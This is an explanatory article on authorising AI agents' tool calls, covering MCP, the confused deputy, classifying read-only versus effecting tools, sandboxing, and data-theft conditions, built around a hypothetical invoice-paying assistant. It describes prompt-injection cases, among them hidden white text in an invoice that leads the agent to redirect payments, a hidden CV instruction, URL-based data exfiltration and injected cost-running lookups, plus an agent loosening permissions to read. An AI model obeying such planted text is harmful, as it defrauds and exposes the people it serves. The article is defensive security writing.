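# Authorising the actions of AI agents: identity, delegated authority, and the difference between reading and acting

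## What authorising an agent's action involves

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task someone has set. A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a tool and its arguments. Software outside the model then reads, computes or changes something in response. Searching a mailbox and paying a bill both take tool calls. Authorising a call means deciding whether it may go ahead.

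Computer systems have made authorisation decisions for about sixty years, mostly about people who had logged in or programs whose code somebody had written and tested. Agents fit neither case well. An agent acts with authority borrowed from a principal (a person, organisation or program whose authority a system can represent, limit and record), but the principal does not choose the individual requests. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the party that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. A credential is anything that proves identity or authority to a service, such as a password or a key. When someone pays a bill on a bank's website, the same person wants the payment, fills in the form and types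 the password. When separate parties do these jobs, a payment can go through even though nobody entitled to make it wanted it.

### An assistant that pays invoices

A hypothetical small firm receives about 40 supplier invoices a month. Its bookkeeper gives them to an agent with six tools.

| Tool | What one call does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Returns messages that match a query | Accounts mailbox |
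| Read attachment | Returns the text of an attached file | Accounts mailbox |
| Look up order | Returns what the firm ordered and at what price | Order database |
| Change supplier record | Alters stored details, such as a bank account number | Supplier database |
| Send payment | Transfers money out of the firm's account | Bank |
| Send reply | Emails a supplier from the firm's address | Mail service |

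Some of these tools only return information and others change something outside the agent, and this difference matters a good deal for permissions. The firm's owner has also set limits of 500 euros for any one payment and a total of 5,000 euros a month. Ten payments at the upper limit would use up the monthly total, and the arrangement works only while the average invoice is 125 euros or less. The limits cap losses but do not prevent them, since a payment of 480 euros to a fraudster satisfies both.

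### The path of one tool call

Developers commonly connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a message format that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, treats the protocol as the de facto standard. MCP appeals to developers because they can write one connector for a service, and any application that follows the format can use it. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026.

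The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host and a set of servers. The host is the application that runs the model and talks to the user. A server is a program that offers tools, for example all the mail tools or all the bank tools. For each server, the host contains a small component called a client, which handles the traffic with that server.

Suppose the bookkeeper types "Pay today's invoices if they match an order." The host has already fetched each server's list of tools, and it gives the model the request along with each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The model searches the mailbox, reads an attachment, looks up the order, and then writes a call to the payment tool with an amount of 312 euros and an account number. The model needs no credential to choose this action, because the call is still only text and nothing has happened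 at the bank.

The host then decides whether the call goes ahead. MCP makes the host responsible for security policy, consent and the user's decisions about permission, so the host can compare the proposed payment with the firm's limits or ask the bookkeeper to confirm it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there "should" always be a human who can refuse a call. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation, so a host that forwards every call without a check still complies with MCP.

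If the host allows the payment, its client sends the request to the bank's tool server with an access token, a credential for limited use. The client gets the token beforehand from an authorisation server, which asks the user for consent where necessary. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the tool server to check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. The tool server can then refuse a request that goes beyond what the token permits.

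There are two large exceptions. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server may check nothing. And a tool server that runs on the user's own machine and connects to the host directly, not over the web, should take its credentials from its environment, which in practice means the settings someone entered when installing it.

The tool server must then call the bank's own systems. It must not forward the client's token, which was meant for the tool server alone, so it presents a separate credential. The bank applies its own rules about valid credentials, available funds and account limits, and either moves the 312 euros or refuses. The result returns through the tool server and the client to the conversation, where the model reads it and may make another call.

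The host, the tool server and the bank could each have stopped that payment, but they are not equally well placed to judge it. Only the host has the full conversation. MCP is designed to withhold it from the servers so that, for example, a weather tool cannot read about the firm's debts. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that the bank, which moves the money, has the least information about why the payment was requested. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes how a user's restriction is gradually lost between the host and the service that acts. An instruction to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and then a check that the token is valid. Although each step verifies something, none enforces the user's instruction. For the bookkeeper, "pay this invoice if it matches the order" can be reduced in the same way to "may make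 payments".

### Authentication and authorisation

That path involved two checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that request is allowed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) already distinguished the two terms, and web services still return different codes for the two failures. Under MCP, a missing or invalid token gets a 401 response, while a valid token that does not cover the operation gets a 403.

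Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet, of which 40.55%, or a little over 3,200, exposed their tools without authentication. Some tools, such as a currency converter, may be harmless to leave open. The researchers who took that measurement also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth, the web's usual system for granting limited access, and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

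The NSA guide describes a failure of authorisation in the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code in collections called repositories. Users gave the tools blanket access to act on their behalf, so the tools could read and write across both private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could therefore copy private material into a public repository without the user noticing. The fault was that users had to grant so much access to get anything done. Better proof of identity would not have helped, because GitHub could already tell whose account was being used.

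### Principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on computers shared by many people. Three of them matter most in designing agent permissions.

Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job needs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even where everyone is honest. The invoice assistant doesn't need the payroll mailbox. If it can't open that mailbox, a mistake by the model can't put salaries from it into a reply to a supplier.

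Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Their warning applies to MCP, where users often approve a server only once, when they connect to it. According to the NSA guide, an approved server can often change what it does, or what data it reaches, without prompting new approval.

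Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses anything nobody has expressly allowed. The argument for this is that people notice mistakes sooner. If the owner forgets to put a new supplier on a list of permitted payees, the payment fails and someone complains that afternoon. If the owner instead keeps a list of forbidden payees and leaves a fraudster off it, the payment succeeds, and the error may go unnoticed for months.

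Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles worked best as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves careful review, but the designer may still decide that the violation does not matter.

### The confused deputy

A program can do harm with its permissions without exceeding them. The standard example is a "nearly true story" in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

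Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates written code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and write them to a file called STAT in the compiler's own directory, SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learnt that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

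Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but then the engineers would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers later added the licence.

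Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both Tymshare and the customer. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using. So a customer with no right to write to the billing file got the compiler, which had that right, to do it. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats", or declare whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed to switch between more than two sources of authority.

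Hardy preferred a different remedy, called a capability. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for STAT, and the customer would have to supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to BILL would have no ticket for it, and so could not get the compiler to write to it just by giving its name.

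### Why an agent is easier to confuse

The invoice assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the firm's authority over a bank account, and it reads text from people who have none. A PDF invoice might contain a line of white text on a white background, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the assistant should update the record and pay 480 euros today. If the model complies, it calls the tool that changes supplier records and then the one that sends payments. Whoever wrote the line has no authority over the account, but the token is valid, the assistant is allowed to use both tools, and the amount is under the limit.

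Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in something the agent reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The candidate has no access to the system and only needs it to read the file.

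David C's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the user's input to the database through a separate channel, so that the database never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such channel. It receives the bookkeeper's request and the supplier's invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to give priority to real instructions, marking outside text as data or trying to detect attacks. David C thinks there is a good chance that none of these measures will ever fully solve the problem, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and constraining those actions with ordinary code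 outside the model.

Hardy's remedy therefore carries over only in part. Tickets helped the compiler because its code reliably distinguished the file the customer had named from the compiler's own. A model that has just read the mailbox can't be relied on to make that kind of distinction. If it holds one ticket for the bookkeeper's business and another for the supplier's, the white text may cause it to use the wrong one, so other software has to keep the two apart.

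The older principles are also harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs. Hardy remarks that to find the flaw in the compiler, someone would have had to examine every situation in which it wrote a file. That would have been tedious, but the code was there to read. An agent "writes its own program", as Wei and Xiong put it, choosing its tool calls, their order and their arguments during the task, partly in response to what it has just read. Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what the job needs, and two plans for the same job may need quite different permissions. Wei and Xiong give the example of an agent asked for a report, which it could draft locally from approved records or produce by sending the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that fit the second plan exactly would still be excessive, because the first plan doesn't require disclosing the records.

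In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in February, on behalf of the US standards agency NIST, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict, among other things. Wei and Xiong propose granting permission for effects rather than tools, specifying which data the agent may read, who may receive it, what may change and how much the agent may spend. Theirs is a formal model that they have not measured in operation. It suits the firm, though, because the owner cannot list this month's tool calls in advance but can list the suppliers, their account numbers and the most that any of them should receive.

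## Separating tools that only read from tools that change things

An owner who authorises an agent's effects has to know which tool calls have effects. This seems easy for the invoice assistant, because looking up an order changes nothing and sending a payment moves money. It is harder for a tool that runs any database command the model writes, or one that opens any web page.

A sensing action changes what the agent knows and nothing else that matters to the task or to other people. An effecting action changes something outside the agent, such as a file, a balance or another person's inbox. Researchers worked out this distinction for robots and planning programs decades before language models could call tools.

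### Knowledge and the world

Planning is the study of how a program can choose a series of actions to reach a goal. Classical planners assumed complete knowledge of the world, so they needed only actions that change things. A robot in an unfamiliar building lacks this knowledge and must sometimes act just to learn something. *Cognitive Robotics* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2007) describes sensing actions as those that give the robot information but "leave the world unchanged otherwise".

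The mathematics keeps the world and the agent's knowledge apart. Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, write the two as a pair ⟨s, Σ⟩, where s is the real state of the world and Σ is the set of states the agent thinks it may be in. An ordinary action a turns the real state into Res(a, s), the result of doing a in s, and does the same to every state in Σ:

⟨s, Σ⟩ becomes ⟨Res(a, s), {Res(a, s′) : s′ in Σ}⟩

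A sensing action that tests a fact f leaves s alone and removes from Σ every state that disagrees with s about f:

⟨s, Σ⟩ becomes ⟨s, {s′ in Σ : s′ agrees with s on f}⟩

Suppose the invoice assistant does not know whether the firm agreed a price of 312 euros. Σ then contains some states in which the firm agreed that price and others in which it did not. Looking up the order eliminates one of these groups without changing the order.

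Son and Baral were simplifying an earlier formulation by Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque, who had adapted work by Robert Moore. Scherl and Levesque put both kinds of action into one rule, which Levesque and Lakemeyer also explain. If Possible(s) is the set of situations that an agent in s cannot rule out, the rule amounts to this:

Possible(do(a, s)) = {do(a, s′) : s′ in Possible(s), and a gives the same reading in s′ as in s}

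Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, and a reading is the true-or-false result that the action returns. After an action, the agent considers a situation possible if and only if it results from doing the same action in a situation the agent already considered possible, and the action returns the same reading there as it does in reality. Scherl and Levesque proved that under this rule a knowledge-producing action changes only what the agent knows.

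Son and Baral give the example of a security door. Pushing the door opens it if it is unlocked but jams it permanently if it is locked. Flipping the lock switches it between locked and unlocked. If an agent doesn't know whether the door is locked, no fixed series of pushes and flips will always work. If it can check the lock first, it can flip it only when necessary and then push. Taking away an agent's ability to read can therefore make its changes more dangerous. For example, an assistant that can pay but can't look up orders has no way to check an order before paying for it.

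### "Find out" and "make true"

Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld applied these ideas from robotics to software. Their "softbot" did jobs on a UNIX computer by issuing the commands a person would type. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner for the softbot that distinguishes causal effects, which change the outside world, from observational effects, which change only the planner's model of it. The planner also distinguishes conditions it needs to learn about, marked "find-out", from conditions it may bring about, marked "satisfy".

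The marks on goals help prevent an agent from changing a fact it was only asked to check. If the bookkeeper asks whether the firm has paid invoice 88, an agent that treats payment as a goal to achieve could pay the invoice and then correctly answer yes. *Leap Before You Look*, a NASA report on a related planner called PUCCINI, addresses this with goals marked "initially", which concern whether something was true at the start. An action that changes the fact cannot achieve such a goal, because it only obscures the original value.

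In the softbot's description of `ls`, the UNIX command that lists the files in a directory, all the effects are observational. But one of its preconditions, that the directory must be readable, is marked "satisfy", so a planner whose goal is only to read may first change the directory's permissions. An agent can do the same when a read fails and it tries to give itself access. A host should treat the call that changes the permissions as a change, whatever its purpose.

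Changes can also make earlier readings out of date. For the softbot, compressing a file makes its length unknown again, even if the agent has just measured it. Similarly, an assistant that checks a supplier's details and then alters the record needs to check the details again before relying on them.

### Safe methods on the web

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with websites, also distinguishes reading from making changes. Every request names a method, such as GET to fetch a page, POST to submit a form or DELETE to remove something. RFC 9110, the 2022 standard that defines these methods, classes a method as safe if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. The safe methods are GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE.

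The standard separately defines idempotent methods, for which several identical requests are intended to have the same effect on the server as one. Every safe method is idempotent, but so is DELETE, because deleting a record a second time has no further effect. Idempotence helps a programmer decide whether to repeat a request that may have failed, but an idempotent request can still change data.

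RFC 9110 is less strict than the planning theorists about what a read may do. A server may write a log entry when it answers a GET request, or even charge an advertiser for the click. GET still counts as safe because the client didn't ask for these effects and isn't accountable for them. Some leeway is unavoidable, since almost every request to a computer leaves a trace somewhere. Whoever sets an agent's permissions has to decide which effects matter. A line in a server log probably doesn't, but a credit agency's fee of four euros per company lookup may well matter, particularly if the agent repeats the lookup 200 times.

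### Why reads can have looser permission

A pure read changes nothing outside the agent, so a host can repeat it, run it alongside other reads, or run it on a guess and discard the result. For example, when the assistant opens an invoice, the host might fetch the matching order record in advance and discard it if the model never requests it.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, state the reason in terms of language-model agents. They divide an agent's situation into an epistemic state, meaning its context and accumulated information, and a world state, meaning the changes it has made outside. Software can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting the conversation off at an earlier point. It can roll back the world state only so far as the particular actions allow. Reads need no undoing, so a user who changes the instructions halfway through a task loses nothing by the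 reads already done. (Zhai and colleagues call these actions "idempotent", a narrower use of the word than the web's, since a DELETE request would not qualify.)

Payments have none of these conveniences. Suppose the firm has paid out 4,700 euros of its 5,000-euro monthly limit, and the host sends two 250-euro payments at once. Each may pass a check against the recorded 4,700, and together they bring the total to 5,200. If the host makes a payment on a wrong guess, the money reaches somebody else's account before the host learns of the mistake. Changes may also outlast the task. If the assistant stores a false account number for a supplier, next month's payments will go there too, even if nobody runs the assistant before then.

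The owner can therefore reasonably give standing permission for a defined set of reads while putting tighter limits on each change. The set needs to be defined because reading can also do serious harm, by exposing private information or bringing an attacker's instructions into the conversation (see the next section). Reads also use resources, and Golden and colleagues found that redundant ones used enough in practice that they built much of their planner around avoiding them. A cap on lookups per task is usually enough to control this use.

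### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005 Google released the Web Accelerator, a free program that tested this reasoning on many websites at once. It made browsing faster by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them, and it discarded the ones the user didn't want. The HTTP standard of the time seemed to allow this, because following a link sends a GET request and the standard advised against using GET for anything except retrieval.

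Many web applications ignored the advice and put actions such as "delete" behind ordinary links. The accelerator ran on the user's computer and worked inside their logged-in sessions, so its requests had the same authority as the user's clicks. A header marked these requests as prefetches, and developers could block them by checking for it, but applications that didn't check treated them as clicks. Within days 37signals, which made the online organiser Backpack, was warning other developers that the accelerator was following delete links and removing people's pages. Boxes that asked "Are you sure?" gave no protection because they were scripts that ran when a person clicked, and the accelerator requested the link's address without clicking.

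Under the standard, the applications were at fault for the lost pages because they had used a safe method for an unsafe action. If an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, RFC 9110 now requires the site's owner to disable that action for requests that use a safe method.

The argument for looser permission still holds, but only for calls that really are reads, and the accelerator had no way to tell which those were. An agent with a tool for opening web pages has the same problem. An email may contain a link that approves an invoice or cancels an order as soon as anything opens it, so an agent that opens the link just to see what it is also triggers the action.

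### How to classify a tool

A tool should be classified by what a call to it changes outside the agent, judged from the tool's code or behaviour. Names and descriptions are a poor guide. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, found a tool that was described as converting a local PDF file to text but uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as only saving generated code to a file, but it also changed the file's permissions so that any user of the machine could run it.

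Small side effects can matter because of how people work. Under IMAP, a common protocol for fetching mail, the ordinary command for retrieving a message's contents also marks the message as read. If the bookkeeper uses the unread messages as a to-do list, an assistant that searches the mailbox overnight will empty the list by morning. IMAP has another form of the command that doesn't mark the message as read, and a tool that uses it is read-only for this firm's purposes.

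The arguments of a call can matter more than the tool. SQL, the standard language for databases, can retrieve a row or delete a table, so a tool that accepts any SQL is an effecting tool even if its name is "query". Shi, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool described as running queries "safely" on a database of salaries, whose code ran any command it received without checking it and then made the changes permanent. Filtering commands by their first word does not solve this. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a command that starts with SELECT can call a stored function that writes data, and one that starts with WITH can contain a deletion. A better tool for looking up orders accepts only an order number and uses SQL that the programmer wrote in advance.

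Web addresses present a similar problem. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, examine a tool that converts a web page to plain text. Its code checked only that the address wasn't empty, so an attacker could induce the model to request pages from the server's internal network, which outsiders could not otherwise reach. A contributor restricted the tool to web addresses outside the private ranges, but another user pointed out that people could still get round the check. Anyone classifying the tool has to consider every address it will accept, including any that delete something when requested, as in the 2005 case.

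Some tools openly combine reading and changing, such as a "manage order" tool whose argument can be "view" or "cancel". It is best to split such a tool in two. If that's impossible, the host can classify each call by its argument, provided it has a list of every permitted value and treats any other value as a change.

When nobody can establish what a tool does, the designer should treat it as changing things, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

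The invoice assistant's six tools come out as follows.

| Tool | What a call changes outside the agent | Class | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Nothing that matters | Sensing | That it can't move, label or delete messages |
| Read attachment | Nothing, if the message stays marked as unread | Sensing | That it processes the file locally and opens no links in it |
| Look up order | Nothing | Sensing | That it accepts an order number, not free SQL |
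| Change supplier record | The account that later payments go to | Effecting | Which fields it can alter |
| Send payment | The firm's balance and somebody else's | Effecting | Who can be paid, and how much |
| Send reply | A supplier's inbox, and perhaps what the supplier does next | Effecting | Who can receive it, and what it can attach |

The white-text fraud described earlier depends on the fourth tool, which changes records. This tool is the easiest to underrate because changing a record looks routine and moves no money. The firm may decide that the assistant doesn't need it, since suppliers rarely change banks and the bookkeeper can enter the new number after a phone call.

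### MCP's four hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool server attach labels, called annotations, to each tool. Four of them describe the tool's behaviour. The March 2025 revision introduced them, and a later post on the MCP blog explains their purpose and limits.

| Hint | What "true" asserts | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
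| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open range of outside parties | True |

A host that follows the pessimistic defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Hosts vary in how strictly they follow these defaults. Today they most often use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, which a later section covers.

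`destructiveHint` is a poor measure of danger because it distinguishes tools that destroy data from tools that add it. A payment only adds a transaction to the bank's records, and an email only adds a message to somebody's inbox. A server's author could honestly label both tools as non-destructive, and a host that warned users only about destructive tools would run both without a warning. `readOnlyHint` is more useful for permissions.

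Each label also applies to a whole tool and stays the same from call to call, so it can't show that one SQL command reads and the next one deletes. A working group of companies that use MCP, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, is considering whether software should evaluate some annotations at run time instead.

The larger weakness is that whoever writes the server also writes the labels. A malicious server can label a tool read-only when it actually deletes the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this when reviewing the original proposal, wondering how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and require clients to distrust it unless they trust the server.

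A host therefore can't rely on an unknown server's read-only label to decide whether to relax a check, which is the label's only purpose. The host should treat the tool as if it had no label. If the server marks a tool as destructive, though, the host loses little by adding a check.

A tool's label can be wrong even when the server's owner is trusted. The firm may run its own order server and have no reason to suspect its programmer of lying, but the programmer can still add a feature and forget to change the label.

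### What published tools do

The share of agent tool use that involves changing things has grown quickly. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use.

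"Use" here means downloads of the software packages that contain the tools. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, covering 42,498 tools, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Installing a browser server with 20 tools for clicking and typing and one for reading pages would add 20 uses to the action count and one to the perception count, even if an agent only ever read pages with it. Programmers also dominate the figures, since servers for software development and other IT work account for 90% of server downloads. If each published tool is counted once, 36% are action tools and about half are perception tools. The 65% is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that let agents act, but weak evidence about the proportion of calls that change something.

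Most of the rise comes from general-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are the hardest to classify because the same click tool can turn a page of search results or buy a flight, depending on what is under the pointer. Specialised tools for moving money have multiplied too. Stein counted 47 public servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

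Labels have not kept up. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked every server with a remote address for its list of tools. Of 9,234 such servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, giving 98,291 tools in total. One publisher supplied 45% of these tools, all with the four hints filled in, so Trofimov and Novikov also give most figures without that publisher.

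| Share of tools | All 98,291 | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Labelled as making destructive changes | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The second column better shows what a developer will find when choosing servers from many sources. Nearly half of those tools have no labels, so a host that applied MCP's defaults strictly would treat them all as potentially destructive, including any currency converters and dictionaries. Labels may be even rarer on popular open-source servers. Shi, Fu and colleagues collected 1,856 tools from 100 such projects on GitHub and found that 325, or about 18%, had annotations of any kind.

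Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so their census does not measure whether the labels are true. The nearest evidence comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues, who compared tools' descriptions with their code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 17,030 of the tools had descriptions. For each of these, their software gathered the code that a call would run and asked a language model whether the description and code were consistent. It then asked whether they were inconsistent, and used a third query if the two answers disagreed. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of all those extracted. Flagged tools appeared on 35% of the servers.

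The researchers then checked 400 results by hand, half of them flagged and half passed. Eight of the 200 flagged tools were consistent, and five of the 200 passed tools were not. The software had passed about 15,100 tools, so if the same rate holds for all of them, it missed nearly 400 mismatches, and the true figure is closer to 13% of the tools that have descriptions. This estimate is rough because the sample is small.

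Most of these mismatches would not mislead anyone about whether a tool reads or acts. The most common kind, 35.4% of the total, is a description that overstates what the code can do. Undeclared side effects, such as altered files, hidden uploads and heavy use of the machine, make up 24.8%, or roughly 470 tools, about one in 40 of all the tools extracted. Some of the other mismatches are also relevant. One tool was described as requiring the user to approve each order to a trading exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately.

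None of these studies measured how often a tool marked `readOnlyHint: true` changes something. A reasonable first guess is that one in 40 tools has effects that its author did not disclose. The risk is small for an assistant with six tools that the firm has inspected, but someone who connects an agent to 200 tools from unfamiliar servers should expect a few of them to have undisclosed effects.

### Making "read-only" true

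The Model Context Protocol post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a confined environment) wherever a designer needs a guarantee rather than a hint. The general method is to remove the tool's ability to change things, so that its code and the model's instructions to it matter much less.

For a database, the administrator creates a separate account for the tool server and gives it permission only to retrieve rows, and only from the tables it needs. If the model writes a command to delete the orders, the database rejects it. The description of the salary tool as querying "safely" would have been accurate if its server had used such an account. Some stored functions run with the rights of the person who created them and can write data even when the caller can't, so the administrator should withdraw the account's access to those functions.

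Some tool servers instead run each query in a read-only transaction, in which the database rejects changes until the transaction ends. This is weaker than restricting the account because, if the tool accepts several commands at once, a query that begins with COMMIT ends the transaction, and the commands after it run with the account's full rights. The restriction should be on the account, where the text of a query can't lift it. A firm with a larger database can also point the agent at a read-only copy, which stops a badly written query from slowing down the database for everyone else.

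File access can be restricted in a similar way. An operating system can mount a directory as read-only for a particular program, so that the program can open the files in it but not write to it. The program must not have administrator rights, or it could remount the directory without the restriction. Some legitimate tools fail under this restriction. Shi, Zhang and colleagues describe one that returned the text of a document, as it was supposed to, but first saved its intermediate results to disk. The host can give such a tool its own temporary directory and delete it after the task.

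Blocking network access stops tools from sending data out. If the host runs the attachment reader in a sandbox with no network connection, a converter that relies on an undisclosed outside service stops working, and the firm learns about the uploads before any invoice leaves its systems. If a tool needs the network, the host can restrict it to a list of permitted addresses. The order lookup, for example, only needs to reach the order database.

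None of this can make a remote service read-only. If the assistant holds a credential that lets it make payments, the bank will accept a payment however carefully the firm has confined the program that sends it. Allowing only GET requests helps with well-built services, but other services still carry out actions in response to GET requests. The dependable restriction is a view-only credential, which the service itself enforces and which many banks and mail providers offer.

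The firm can combine these measures by running its tools as two separate programs. One contains the mail search, the attachment reader and the order lookup, and has a view-only mail credential, a read-only database account and a short list of permitted network addresses. The other contains the payment and reply tools and holds the credentials they need. An attacker who uses a malicious PDF to take over the attachment reader can then read only what the reader could already read, and cannot steal the bank credential because it is held in the other program. The host can let calls to the first program run freely, within limits on what they may read, and check only calls to the second.

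An administrator should test the arrangement before anyone relies on it, and again whenever the tools or accounts change. The administrator can log in with the reading program's credentials and confirm that every attempt to alter an order, save a file, move a message or contact an outside address fails.

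## Limiting what an agent may read

Standing permission to read is safe only within limits. Surapani and colleagues hold that even low-risk read calls need authorising. They describe an inbox as both something an agent reads and a source of hostile instructions.

### How reading does harm

Once private data is in the model's context, meaning the text it works from, the model may use it in any later call. Data can leak this way even without an attacker. If the assistant looks up what two timber merchants charge and then writes to one of them about an invoice, it may mention the other's price by mistake. As Wei and Xiong point out, revoking read access does not recall information that has already got out.

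Reading also lets other people influence the agent through prompt injection. Anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox can send text for the invoice assistant to read.

Some requests that fetch information also send information out. A web address can contain any text, and a website's owner can record every address that visitors request. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has collected many cases. In one from September 2025, hidden text in a PDF could make the agent in Notion, a document service, put details of a company's clients into a web address and pass that address to the agent's search tool. Such a request isn't a true sensing action, because it changes what an outsider knows, but most people would class a search tool as read-only.

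Finally, reads cost money and use up allowances. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) lists higher running costs among an attacker's possible goals. Suppose an attachment contains 300 company names and a hidden instruction to run a credit check on each. If the assistant follows it, at four euros a check the firm loses 1,200 euros, and its payment limits don't help because the assistant hasn't paid anyone. The checks may also exhaust a daily quota that the bookkeeper needs, and they leave the credit agency with a record of the companies the firm seemed to be investigating.

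### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. External communication includes email, any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, and any link that the agent shows the user to click.

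The condition applies to combinations of tools. A mail search that is harmless by itself becomes dangerous when the agent also has a tool that opens web addresses. Users of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often mix tools from several servers, so the MCP post treats risk as a property of the whole session, meaning one continuous conversation with the model.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's own emails and documents, had all three capabilities in 2025. The security firm Aim Security found a flaw it named EchoLeak, which could have let an attacker extract information from a user's connected Microsoft services without the user clicking anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Microsoft patched it and said nobody had exploited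 it. The case shows that even a large vendor can ship this combination by accident.

The condition covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). The white-text fraud from the first section takes the firm's money without leaking any private data. Useful assistants also tend to need all three capabilities. The invoice assistant, for example, reads order records, opens strangers' attachments and replies to suppliers. The owner can use the condition to recognise that this combination is dangerous, but not to decide which capability to remove.

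### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta borrowed the form of its rule from a 2019 rule for programmers of the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) describes in *The Rule Of 2*. The Chromium rule allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

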